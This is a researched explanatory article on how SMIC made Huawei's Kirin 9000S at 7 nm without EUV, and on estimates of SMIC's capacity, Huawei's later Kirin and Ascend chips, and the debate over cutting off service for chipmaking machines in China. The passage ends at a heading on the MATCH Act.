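# Huawei's Kirin 9000S chip and the case for ending service on chipmaking machines in China

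## How was the Kirin 9000S made, and what did the teardown show?

The Kirin 9000S is the main processor of the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone that the Chinese company Huawei put on sale on 29 August 2023. Huawei's HiSilicon arm designed the chip. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced maker of processors, manufactured it at a level of miniaturisation that the industry calls 7 nanometres (7 nm). The United States had tried to prevent this by cutting Huawei off in 2020 from the foreign factories that had made its chips, and by restricting sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. SMIC still made the chip, using imported machines that depend on foreign spare parts and engineers. The Kirin 9000S therefore started a long argument in Washington over whether it is enough to stop selling such machines, or whether their makers should also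 stop repairing them.

Huawei launched the phone while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department runs the export controls, was visiting China. Her visit gave the launch added emphasis, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Huawei did not announce who had made the processor, and both it and SMIC stayed silent afterwards, according to the South China Morning Post's *For Chinese chip-making, lack of advanced lithography systems becomes a focal point*. Analysts had to guess, and Perez, Butts and Zhang's *Tech war* quoted one who thought SMIC had made it and another who thought Huawei had built it itself. The phone's 5G connection suggested that something had changed, since the controls had left Huawei's recent flagship phones with 4G processors bought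 from the American firm Qualcomm.

### Printing a chip with light

A chip begins on a wafer, a silicon disc that is 300 mm across in modern factories. The factory builds transistors and then wiring on the wafer, layer by layer, and cuts it into several hundred rectangles called dies, each of which is one chip. The pattern of each layer comes from lithography. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the lithography business, describes a lithography machine, or scanner, as essentially a projector. It shines light through a mask that carries the pattern, shrinks the image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Other machines etch the printed pattern into the material underneath and deposit new material on top.

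Each generation of this process is called a node and has a name such as 7 nm or 5 nm. A smaller number means denser transistors, but according to the online reference work WikiChip, it is a commercial label and does not correspond to any dimension on the chip. Engineers compare processes by pitch, the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. In the first 7 nm process of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's leading contract chipmaker, the most closely spaced wires have a pitch of 40 nm. The fins, thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current in a modern transistor, have a pitch of 30 nm.

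How fine a pattern can a single exposure print? The Rayleigh criterion gives the answer:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, from the coating to the design of the mask, and ASML puts its physical minimum at 0.25. SMIC's best scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. With air between the lens and the wafer, the aperture cannot exceed 1. In 2003 ASML developed an "immersion" technique that projects the light through a layer of water instead, which raised the aperture to 1.35. At a practical k1 of 0.28, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm, so one exposure prints lines about 80 nm apart. Even at the minimum k1 of 0.25, the lines would be more than 71 nm apart.

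Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography shortens the wavelength to 13.5 nm. Lenses absorb this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors in a vacuum. With the standard EUV machine's aperture of 0.33 and the same k1, the half-pitch falls to about 11 nm, far smaller than a 7 nm process needs. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never licensed one for export to China. ASML and Japan's Nikon make immersion DUV machines, according to *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. China had no substitute for either type of machine. In August 2023 an official of the country's equipment makers' association told a forum that no Chinese production line had a Chinese lithography machine, the South China Morning Post reported.

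To print wires 40 nm apart with light that stops at 80 nm, a factory needs multi-patterning, which builds one layer through several rounds of work. The usual form, self-aligned double patterning, goes like this:

1. The scanner prints lines 80 nm apart, and an etch turns them into ridges of a sacrificial material, called mandrels.
2. A deposition machine coats the whole surface, ridges included, with a thin, even film.
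3. A plasma etches straight down. It clears the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it standing on the two side walls of each mandrel.
4. A second etch removes the mandrels. Where one ridge stood there are now two thin walls, called spacers, and the lines are 40 nm apart.
5. The factory etches the spacer pattern into the layer beneath.

In quadruple patterning, the spacers serve as mandrels for another round, which halves the pitch again, to about 20 nm. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a laboratory example that starts with an immersion pattern at a 90 nm pitch and halves it twice, to 22.5 nm. The engineers needed two oxide films, plasmas of three different chemistries, and an acid clean between the rounds. An EUV scanner could do the same job far more directly.

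A 7 nm process needs multiple patterning only on some layers. In TSMC's first version, according to WikiChip, the upper wires have a pitch of 76 nm and take one exposure. The gates, which switch the transistors on and off, have a pitch of 57 nm and take double patterning, as do the five lowest wiring layers at 40 nm. Only the fins, at 30 nm, require quadruple patterning. TSMC stopped shrinking its wires at 40 nm so that double patterning would suffice. It began mass production in April 2018 without EUV, and a year later it used EUV for four layers in a variant of the process. Soon after the launch, the chip analyst Dick James wrote in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that the press and politicians had merely assumed 7 nm requires EUV.

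Multi-patterning makes manufacturing harder, though, mostly because of alignment. Spacers form long unbroken lines, so the factory must use further masks to cut them into useful pieces, and each mask has to line up accurately with the existing pattern. Engineers call the misalignment overlay error. A wire in a 40 nm pitch is only about 20 nm wide, and a cut that lands a few nanometres off can damage its neighbour. ASML spent much of the 2010s reducing this error, from 3 nm on its NXT:1950i scanner of 2010 to 1.4 nm on the later NXT:2000i, according to Raaijmakers (2021).

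The extra steps also take time, and each one can ruin chips, which lowers the yield, the share of chips on a finished wafer that work. For example, if a process had 500 steps and each ruined one chip in a thousand, about 61 per cent of the chips would survive. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* lists hundreds of steps for the real process. James expected the DUV route to have longer production times and "probably" lower yields.

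### What TechInsights found

TechInsights, an Ottawa company that takes chips apart for paying clients, took apart a Mate 60 Pro for Bloomberg News in the first days of September 2023. Within about 24 hours, TechInsights announced that SMIC had made the processor with N+2, SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process.

That conclusion combines two separate findings, one about the chip's maker and one about its process node. TechInsights attributed the die to SMIC from "various identifying features", which its announcement did not list. It had earlier 14 nm and 7 nm SMIC chips to compare. To identify the node, the team first took measurements that showed features finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than those of known 5 nm chips. It then measured the pitch of the gates, the fins and the lowest wires, which placed the chip at 7 nm.

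A second firm, the French consultancy Yole Group, did its own teardown and was more cautious. *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro* confirmed that the chip was made with a different process than Huawei's earlier Kirin 9000, but only "assumed" that the process was SMIC's N+2. No serious rival explanation has appeared since, and later reporting that cites people with knowledge of the production also names SMIC.

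The Kirin 9000S was made on an older node than its predecessor, the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made for Huawei at 5 nm in 2020, before the American rules took effect. Yet the two dies are almost the same size, 107 mm² for the 9000S and 105 mm² for the 9000. TSMC's 5 nm process fits about 50% more transistors into a given area, so Huawei's designers had fewer to work with on the 9000S. They appear to have saved space by cutting the part of the chip that runs AI software from three cores to two, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a SemiAnalysis teardown of a later Huawei processor.

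TechInsights sells its exact measurements to subscribers, but Ahmad and Wagner give the dimensions of the SMIC process that followed N+2 and the percentages by which they shrank from N+2. This is enough to calculate most of the N+2 dimensions. The table compares them with WikiChip's figures for TSMC. SMIC values marked "about" were calculated this way.

| Dimension | TSMC's first 7 nm process | SMIC N+2 |
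|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | about 63 nm |
| Lowest wiring layer (M0) | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| Next layer (M1) | 40 nm | about 42 nm |
| Next layer (M2) | 40 nm | about 42 nm |
| Next layer (M3) | 40 nm | 44 nm |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 240 nm | 252 nm |

Double patterning on an immersion scanner can produce every wiring pitch in the right-hand column. SMIC used slightly wider spacings than TSMC and recovered the lost density through the layout. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* records a "single diffusion break", a narrower insulating gap between neighbouring cells, which TSMC's first 7 nm process lacked. Scaling the later process's density by cell area gives a rough estimate of 93 million transistors per square millimetre for N+2, compared with WikiChip's 91 million for TSMC's dense cells. Patel, Ahmad and Xie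 (2023) likewise conclude in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that N+2 was a true 7 nm process in density. However, Ahmad and Wagner describe its memory cells as unusually large for the node.

A teardown reveals a chip's structures, materials and dimensions, but these can't show which machines made it, as Jason Abt explained in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* when discussing TechInsights' earlier SMIC analysis. Ahmad and Wagner ran into the same limit in their own laboratory. They could tell double from quadruple patterning by small regular differences in line width, but they would not say which wavelength of light was used for any layer.

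One working phone also gives little indication of how many chips SMIC threw away to get it. Patel and his colleagues tried to infer the yield anyway. They argued that the transistors in the published images looked clean and uniform, and that owners' tests on Chinese forums showed little variation between phones, which suggested that Huawei was not accepting marginal chips. They conceded that none of this was "bullet proof", and they were right, because a laboratory that dissects chips that passed inspection never sees the failures. Yole's cost figures can't establish the yield either, because they come from a model with an assumed yield built into it. Estimates of the yield at the time ranged from 10 per cent to close to that of normal production.

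### Which machines did the work

The evidence about which machines were used to make the chip comes from journalism and inference. In October 2023, a Bloomberg report, published as *Controversial chip in Huawei phone produced on ASML machine* in Air Freight News, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said SMIC had used ASML's immersion DUV scanners along with other companies' tools. ASML declined to comment, and the reporters found no suggestion that its sales had broken any rule. In March 2024, Koc and Hawkins (2024) reported in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* that SMIC had also used equipment from two Californian companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, again citing unnamed people. Some of those people said SMIC had obtained the American tools before the ban of October 2022.

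Ruling out the alternatives makes the general claim more solid than anonymous sources alone would. SMIC had no EUV machine and no Chinese scanner fit for production. A "dry" DUV machine, which doesn't use water, could in principle reach a 40 nm pitch through quadruple patterning, but at a higher cost, and SMIC already had immersion scanners. That leaves immersion scanners, and ASML is by far the most likely supplier.

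The exact model is less certain. Patel and colleagues pointed to ASML's NXT:1980i family, chiefly because TSMC had used the original 1980i to bring its own 7 nm process to more than 100,000 wafers a month, and because Chinese buyers could still import the family in 2023. The choice is plausible, since ASML launched one member, the NXT:1980Di, in 2015 specifically to support multi-patterning, with an overlay of 1.2 nm and a speed of 275 wafers an hour, according to the trade notice *EUV Lithography System* (2015). The newer NXT:2000i is another candidate because ASML presented it for the 7 nm and 5 nm generation, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML Announces Holistic Lithography Product Suite for The 7/5 Nanometer Node*. Neither ASML nor SMIC has said which models produced the Kirin 9000S.

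Sources also disagree about which software Huawei used to design the chip, and examining the die cannot settle the question. Chip designers depend on design-automation programs, and only American companies had mature ones for 7 nm. Those companies had been barred from renewing Huawei's licences since 2020. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei had most likely used pirated copies, since it had announced its own tools only in March 2023, and only for 14 nm. Ahmad and Wagner, writing in 2026, took the chip as a sign that Huawei already had domestic tools at the time.

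### From a mining chip to a phone chip

The Kirin 9000S was not SMIC's first 7 nm product. In July 2022, TechInsights found what appeared to be the technology in a bitcoin mining chip, described in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*. The chip was small, at 19.3 mm², and MinerVa, which sold it, said production had begun in July 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. That article called the process N+2, but later accounts, including SemiAnalysis' own, identify it as N+1, the first-generation process.

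In *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, the semiconductor analyst Scotten Jones (2022) called N+1 a 7 nm "class" process, though its gate and wire pitches matched TSMC's 10 nm process and its fins were spaced even more widely. But its cells were as compact as those of a 7 nm process, and he calculated a density of 89 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the first 7 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Jones thought SMIC's natural next step was to tighten the pitches. He also thought a second-generation process was a reasonable goal for 2023, and Huawei's phone appeared in August that year.

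The move from N+1 to N+2 mattered because mining chips are easier to make than phone processors. They repeat one simple calculation and need little static memory (SRAM), the fast on-chip storage that a phone processor uses in quantity and that is hard to make without defects. TechInsights reported in *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* that N+2 was the first Chinese process at this level in which it had found everything a complete phone processor needs, including SRAM. CSIS judged that in 2021 SMIC had mainly lacked skill with the equipment it already owned. SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, well before the American rules of October 2022, with help from foreign advisers.

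### Had the controls failed?

In editorials quoted by CSIS, Chinese state media took the phone as proof that "extreme suppression by the US has failed". Some American analysts agreed that the sanctions had failed, but saw this as a reason to strengthen them. An article by Patel and his colleagues, subtitled "US Sanctions Have Failed", called for much tighter controls, including limits on servicing existing equipment.

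Raimondo at first promised the "strongest possible" action to protect national security. By April 2024 she sounded less worried. She told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the chip was "years behind what we have in the United States" (Fortune, 2024), and Quartz quoted her as saying that this showed the controls were working.

She was right about the gap. TSMC had reached the same node in 2018, more than five years before the Mate 60 Pro, and both it and Samsung had been producing 5 nm chips since 2020. But the gap is poor evidence that the controls worked, because their stated aim was stricter than keeping China behind. The December 2020 rules on SMIC were meant to stop it at 10 nm, and the October 2022 rules covered logic chips at 16 nm and below. SMIC had passed both limits, and CSIS concluded that its best technology had advanced when the policy was supposed to push it back. The editorials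 also claimed too much. CSIS judged that the chip showed the controls had missed some of their aims, but not that they were strategically useless. SMIC still had no EUV machines and had to use a slower and costlier process.

Commerce Department officials also said in their defence that they had seen no evidence that SMIC could make 7 nm chips "at scale". Koc and Hawkins reported that ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, thought the same.

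## How much can SMIC make on these machines, and what has it made since?

SMIC did not publish its 7 nm output or its yield, so it was hard to refute officials who doubted that it could produce "at scale". The most detailed estimates from the time are in Gregory Allen's paper for CSIS. An industry source told Allen that two SMIC plants in Shanghai, SN1 and SN2, could together process 35,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and 7 nm, and that they were using about a third of this capacity for 7 nm chips. Industry sources put the yield at roughly 50 per cent. TSMC's yield in its early 7 nm production in 2017 was 76 per cent.

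The same paper contains a much larger number, which rests on a hypothetical. Allen supposed that SN2 alone was running 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, as SMIC had planned in 2020, and that every chip worked. With 550 Kirin chips on a wafer, that comes to:

35,000 × 12 × 550 = 231 million chips a year

The figure of 550 chips per wafer is reasonable for a chip of 107 mm². A 300 mm wafer has enough area for about 660, but the round edge and the gaps between chips take up some of it. However, SMIC was not running 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. A third of that capacity at 50 per cent yield gives about 38 million chips a year.

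Even 38 million chips would support a phone business. Huawei expected to sell about 40 million phones in 2023, roughly half of them with the new chips, and 60 million in 2024, most or all of them with SMIC's processors. SMIC could supply enough chips for 2023, but for 2024 it would have had to raise its 7 nm output by more than half, or its yield to nearly 80 per cent. If Allen's sources were right, the Commerce Department's doubts that SMIC could make the chips at scale were already out of date.

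### Capacity since 2023

Allen's sources expected SN1 and SN2 to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, still split between 14 nm and 7 nm. Advanced production appears to have grown more slowly than that suggests. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), relaying a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, puts all Chinese production at the 7 nm and 5 nm levels at fewer than 20,000 wafers. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* specifies that this figure is monthly. Allen's estimate for 2023 works out at about 11,700 wafers a month, so output rose by at most 70 per cent in a little over two years. The Swiss bank UBS, also cited by Tom's Hardware, put China's capacity at 28 nm and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, only part of which can be 7 nm.

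These figures all come from unnamed sources or bank analysts and measure slightly different things, but they are of the same order of magnitude and far below what Beijing wants. Nikkei's sources said China aims for 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, and some spoke of adding another 500,000 by 2030. Nikkei was unsure that production could grow so much while export controls limit the supply of equipment.

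Customers would buy more chips from SMIC if it could make them. Its factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, counting old and new processes together (Luke James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, called SMIC's 7 nm capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them. The government has responded by spreading the work. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and its successor to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, "at the government's direction rather than by choice". Hua Hong may reach several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

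Less is known about SMIC's yield than about its capacity. A rumour that it was 60 to 70 per cent circulated on Chinese social media, but Wccftech reported that a rival leaker, citing a source in China, had dismissed the figure as invented. Neither leaker's claim is strong evidence, and Allen's 2023 figure of 50 per cent is still better sourced than any later one.

### The next Kirin chips

Huawei's next two flagship processors, the Kirin 9010 of 2024 and the Kirin 9020, were also made on N+2, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Without a denser process, Huawei could add circuits only by making the chip bigger. The 9020 measures roughly 140 mm², about 30 per cent more than the 9000S, so a wafer holds about a quarter fewer of them.

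The process changed with the Kirin 9030, which Huawei put in the Mate 80 series in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported on 11 December that the chip's dimensions showed a new process, N+3, which SMIC had developed from its 7 nm technology. Observers had previously guessed at 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved N+2. TechInsights found N+3 denser than N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Its later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which reconstructs the full set of masks, repeats this finding.

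Ahmad and Wagner published their own measurements in June 2026. They compared the 9030 with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a refinement of the company's 7 nm process that uses EUV. Values marked "about" in the table are calculated or approximate.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | about 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Lowest wiring layer (M0) | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
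| Next layer (M1) | about 42 nm | 38 nm | about 57 nm |
| Next layer (M2) | about 42 nm | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The largest change is in the lowest wires, whose 32.5 nm pitch needs quadruple patterning. The line widths in Ahmad and Wagner's cross-sections are consistent with that method. SMIC also moved each gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, where older layouts put it to one side. This makes the cell shorter, and TSMC did not do it on N6. With these changes SMIC slightly exceeded the density of a process that uses EUV, but needed even more multi-patterning.

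N+3 is not dense enough to count as a 5 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner's figures imply that TSMC's 5 nm process has about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about 22 per cent more than N+3. SMIC has therefore closed a little less than half the density gap between N+2 and TSMC's 5 nm process. The Kirin 9030, which is made on N+3, is also inefficient. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 per cent more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5 watts. Some of that gap is due to Huawei's core designs and some to the process, and a comparison of finished phones can't separate the two.

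SMIC could still go further on immersion scanners. Ahmad and Wagner describe a hypothetical N+4 that would match TSMC's 5 nm density by cutting the cell height to 198 nm and the gate pitch to 54 nm. They think each change is plausible alone, but making both would be harder than going from N+2 to N+3. The wiring is part of the difficulty because the scanner is already close to its limit. To make M1 at 38 nm with double patterning, it must print mandrels 76 nm apart, and it can't go below about 71 nm. Shrinking M1 and M2 again would probably require quadruple patterning for both. Each extra pass takes scanner time, so the same machines would make fewer wafers on a denser process.

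In autumn 2026 Huawei tried to get round this by stacking dies. On 1 October it launched the Mate 90 series, with the Kirin 9030 in the basic model, a Kirin 9035 in the Pro and a new Kirin 9050 Pro in the Pro Max (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*). The 9050 Pro consists of two dies bonded together, with each large block of circuitry spread across both, which Huawei calls LogicFolding. The Chinese video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice one open. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi, 2026) reports that the chip has a computing die made on N+3 and a second die, made on the older N+2, that holds the cache memory and the input and output circuits. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the nodes.

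Huawei claims a 55 per cent gain in transistor density without a new node, Li reported in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (2026). IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) gives the figures as 155 million transistors per square millimetre for the 9030 Pro and 238 million for the 9050 Pro. Ahmad and Wagner had pointed out in June that Huawei measures density per unit of package area, so a second layer counts as a gain even if neither layer is denser. Divided between two dies, 238 million is 119 million per square millimetre of silicon, less than the 155 million Huawei gives for the single-layer 9030 Pro.

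Shorter wires may still make the stacked chip faster and reduce its power use, and Huawei reports large power savings. But the design uses a lot of silicon. IT之家 describes die photographs showing two dies of about 121 mm² each, so each phone now needs about 241 mm² of SMIC's wafers, compared with about 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030. The chip also works only if both dies and the bond between them work. IT之家 quotes an online analyst who suspects that the yield of finished packages is low because Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive models.

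### Chips for AI

Huawei must divide these wafers between phone chips and its Ascend processors, which train and run AI models. AI chips are much larger than phone chips, which lowers their yield. If defects land at random and any one of them ruins a chip, doubling the chip's area squares the yield, so a yield of 50 per cent falls to 25. Designers recover part of the loss by switching off faulty cores and selling the chip with the rest working.

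In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, put Huawei's 2025 shipments of Ascend AI chips at 800,000 and say that most of them used a stock of silicon TSMC had made earlier. The 800,000 figure comes from a Wall Street Journal article of April 2025, so it must have been largely a forecast. Because most of the chips did not depend on SMIC's yield, the shipment total indicates little about SMIC's capacity.

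SMIC's capacity will be tested as the stock runs out. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, and Fedasiuk and Torres think China's scanners will "almost certainly" be able to print them. Those dies must then be made into accelerators, some of which need more than one. The Ascend 910C contains two, and if every accelerator did, the target would yield 800,000 accelerators, no more than the shipments reported for 2025.

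A rough calculation suggests that China could make enough wafers for 1.6 million dies a year. CSIS estimated in 2023 that 35,000 wafers a month could produce perhaps 10 million AI chips a year even at low yields, or about 24 working chips per wafer. At that rate, that many dies would need some 67,000 wafers a year, or 5,600 a month. That is more than a quarter of the advanced wafers China was making in early 2026, and Huawei's phone business and the other AI chip designers want the rest.

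Wafers may not be the only limit. A SemiAnalysis article of September 2025, which the institute cites, identified the bottleneck as high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an AI processor. Ten months later, Liang and Li identified it as SMIC's capacity. Both could have been right when they were written, because memory runs short first while a company has a stock of finished dies, and SMIC's capacity matters more once that stock is gone.

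### The cost of doing without EUV

The American Enterprise Institute also says that SMIC's 5 nm process reportedly costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent. It cites a March 2025 item on TechPowerUp, a hardware news site. Wccftech credits a very similar claim, that costs are 50 per cent higher, to Jukanlosreve, an anonymous leaker on X. The figures were projections for a process that SMIC had not yet finished. The process that appeared in the Kirin 9030 nine months later was not a 5 nm one, according to TechInsights' measurements.

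If a wafer costs 40 to 50 per cent more and only 20 per cent of its chips work, each working chip would cost between five and six times as much as it would have at TSMC early in its 7 nm production, when the yield was 76 per cent. The 40 to 50 per cent could instead describe the cost of each working chip, but then the yield can't be anywhere near 20 per cent.

Multi-patterning certainly costs more, though how much more is uncertain, and the cost hasn't stopped anyone from using it. CSIS calculated that at $10,000 a wafer, roughly what Apple had paid TSMC at 7 nm, a subsidy of $4.2 billion a year would buy the entire output of a plant making 35,000 wafers a month. The Chinese government could afford that. SMIC's net profit nearly tripled to $479 million in the second quarter of 2026, James reported, though most of its business is in older chips.

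### How many wafers could the scanners handle?

Fedasiuk and Torres instead approached capacity by counting machines. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide in 2024, of which 129 were immersion scanners. They put China's share of sales at 70 per cent, a figure from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. If China's share of units was the same, about 90 of the 129 scanners, worth 5 to 7 billion dollars, went there. They put the whole Chinese fleet at several hundred.

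The institute concludes that 90 scanners could sustain "several million" 7 nm wafers a year, but it does not show the calculation. At 275 wafers an hour, a scanner that never stops makes 275 × 24 × 365, or about 2.4 million, passes over a wafer in a year, so 90 scanners make about 217 million. The institute says a 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and that a dozen or so critical layers need two to four exposures each. If the 80 steps already include the repeat exposures, 217 million passes are enough for about 2.7 million wafers. If they do not, and twelve layers take four exposures each, a wafer needs 116 passes and the total falls to 1.9 million. Both figures would be higher if some layers were made on simpler machines. The arithmetic supports the institute's estimate as an upper limit, since it assumes the scanners never stop.

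China actually makes fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. That is about an eighth of the lower result, even though the calculation covers only one year's purchases. Scanners stop for maintenance, adjustments between products and test wafers, but even at half speed they could process over 900,000 wafers a year, so downtime cannot explain most of the difference.

A better explanation is that many of these scanners are used to make other products. The 90 went to Chinese buyers of all kinds, and factories use the same models to make 28 nm chips and memory. T.P. Huang, an independent analyst quoted by CSIS, made a lower estimate for SMIC alone. Huang estimated that by the end of 2023 the company would own enough advanced DUV scanners for more than 50,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and 7 nm combined.

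A scanner is also useless without the deposition and etching machines around it, and industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that Chinese suppliers could make less than 10 per cent of the types of advanced equipment in a 7 nm factory. Low yields reduce the number of working chips, and a shortage of memory or packaging can leave good dies unused.

By the same figures, China's present 7 nm output of 240,000 wafers a year would require eight to twelve scanners running at full rated speed. At half speed, two dozen would be enough, provided that SMIC could keep them in good working order.

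## Why did attention turn from selling machines to servicing them?

SMIC bought most of its machines lawfully, when American rules were narrow and Dutch and Japanese rules restricted little besides EUV. By the time the three governments brought their controls closer together, the machines were already in China. Anyone who still wanted to reduce SMIC's output needed a way to affect equipment it already had.

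### How SMIC got its machines

The US Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List, its list of organisations to which exports need a licence, in December 2020. Its policy was to presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and to judge all other applications case by case. Apart from EUV machines, almost nothing fits that description. Industry sources told CSIS that a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90 per cent of its equipment when it moves from 14 nm to 10 nm and below. Suppliers pointed this out in their applications, and the department often approved them. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it granted 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for sales to SMIC. Tools that American companies built in Singapore or Malaysia often needed no licence, because the terms covered only goods of American origin. The department began refusing nearly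 all applications for SMIC's most advanced plants only after August 2021.

The rules of October 2022 were much stricter and already contained a servicing cutoff. They barred American companies from supplying machines or spare parts to any Chinese factory the companies knew was making logic chips at 16 nm or below. They also restricted other help to such factories, including maintenance and advice, from "US persons" (American citizens, residents and companies). In practice this ended all lawful American shipments to SMIC's SN1 and SN2 plants. The aim was to make Chinese chipmakers close their advanced lines or go back to older chips.

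Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a maker of flash memory, had to abandon plans for its most advanced product. But according to press reports cited by CSIS, it was soon confident enough to restart advanced production, using subsidies, machines it already owned, new Dutch and Japanese equipment, and Chinese tools that were getting better. SMIC had stockpiled machines and possibly spare parts. South Korean companies sold parts for American equipment and trained Chinese staff to maintain it. Some industry sources alleged that SMIC was using shell companies to deceive American suppliers. Others denied that anyone was diverting whole machines, and neither side offered proof.

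The first attempt to cut off support covered only part of SMIC's suppliers. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch licensing rules in September, and the Netherlands let companies complete deliveries under earlier licences until 1 January 2024. Chinese buyers used the time to import $5.0 billion of chipmaking machines in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. The Dutch government broadened its controls again in September 2024. Even then, the rules banned only the most advanced immersion scanners throughout China, and the others only for named companies, according to the Center for a New American Security's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025).

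### The argument for ending service

The case for a cutoff can be set out in five steps:

1. China already has the machines. Ethan Chiu, writing for the legal site Lawfare, counts 343 DUV machines on which its advanced chipmaking relies.
2. A ban on new sales leaves those machines running.
3. They need continuing maintenance, spare parts and software.
4. Few companies can provide this support.
5. If those companies stop, China will therefore make fewer advanced chips.

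Hardly anyone disputes that the machines are already in China or that a sales ban leaves them running, but there is disagreement about how much outside help they need and who else could provide it. CNAS says only ASML can do the specialised maintenance on its immersion scanners, while the American Enterprise Institute says ASML "often" does it. The South Korean parts dealers show that machines can sometimes be supported without the original maker, though the dealers were supporting American equipment, not Dutch scanners.

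Patel and his colleagues had called for limits on servicing in 2023. Allen, in his CSIS paper that year, was less sure that such limits would work. He urged the United States and its allies to crack down on third-party sales of spare parts, but doubted that even a full ban on American exports to SMIC would close SN1 and SN2. He saw a clear path to closing them only through China-wide restrictions by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The three countries would have to act together and without warning, and their restrictions would have to cover many kinds of goods, especially raw materials.

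Later authors had fewer doubts. In December 2025, CNAS proposed that Washington work with its allies to stop maintenance of immersion scanners in China. It argued that this had a legal basis because advanced Chinese factories had probably obtained some equipment in breach of US controls and had made chips for restricted companies such as Huawei. In April 2026, Fedasiuk and Torres wanted Congress to direct the administration to seek a cutoff through diplomacy, with American jurisdiction over components and software as a last resort. In October 2026, Chiu added in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that servicing helps China develop its own scanners, and argued that existing US rules already offered a response.

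The narrowest of these proposals would ban service to named companies, but the government would have to keep up with new subsidiaries and shell companies. CNAS would avoid that problem by covering immersion scanners across China. Fedasiuk and Torres would set technical thresholds, such as overlay accuracy, and stop service for any machine that meets them, whoever owns it. Their approach is the most precise about machines, but it ignores what the machines make, so a threshold low enough to cover SMIC's scanners would also cover many that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

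### From diplomacy to legislation

American officials asked the Dutch government in spring 2024 to stop ASML from servicing some of its machines in China. That August, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch would probably let some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts lapse at the end of the year. Even if some did lapse, ASML was still actively maintaining machines in China in December 2025 despite American pressure, according to CNAS.

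The Commerce Department issued another rule in December 2024. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the rule extended controls to tools that can serve both old and new nodes, and restricted software that could adapt older DUV machines for multi-patterning. It also applied American controls to more foreign-made equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which left regulation of ASML's work in China largely to the Dutch government.

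In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called for a ban on immersion scanner sales to all of China and for closer coordination with allies. Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest allied suppliers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022, the year of the first countrywide controls.

### What the MATCH Act would do

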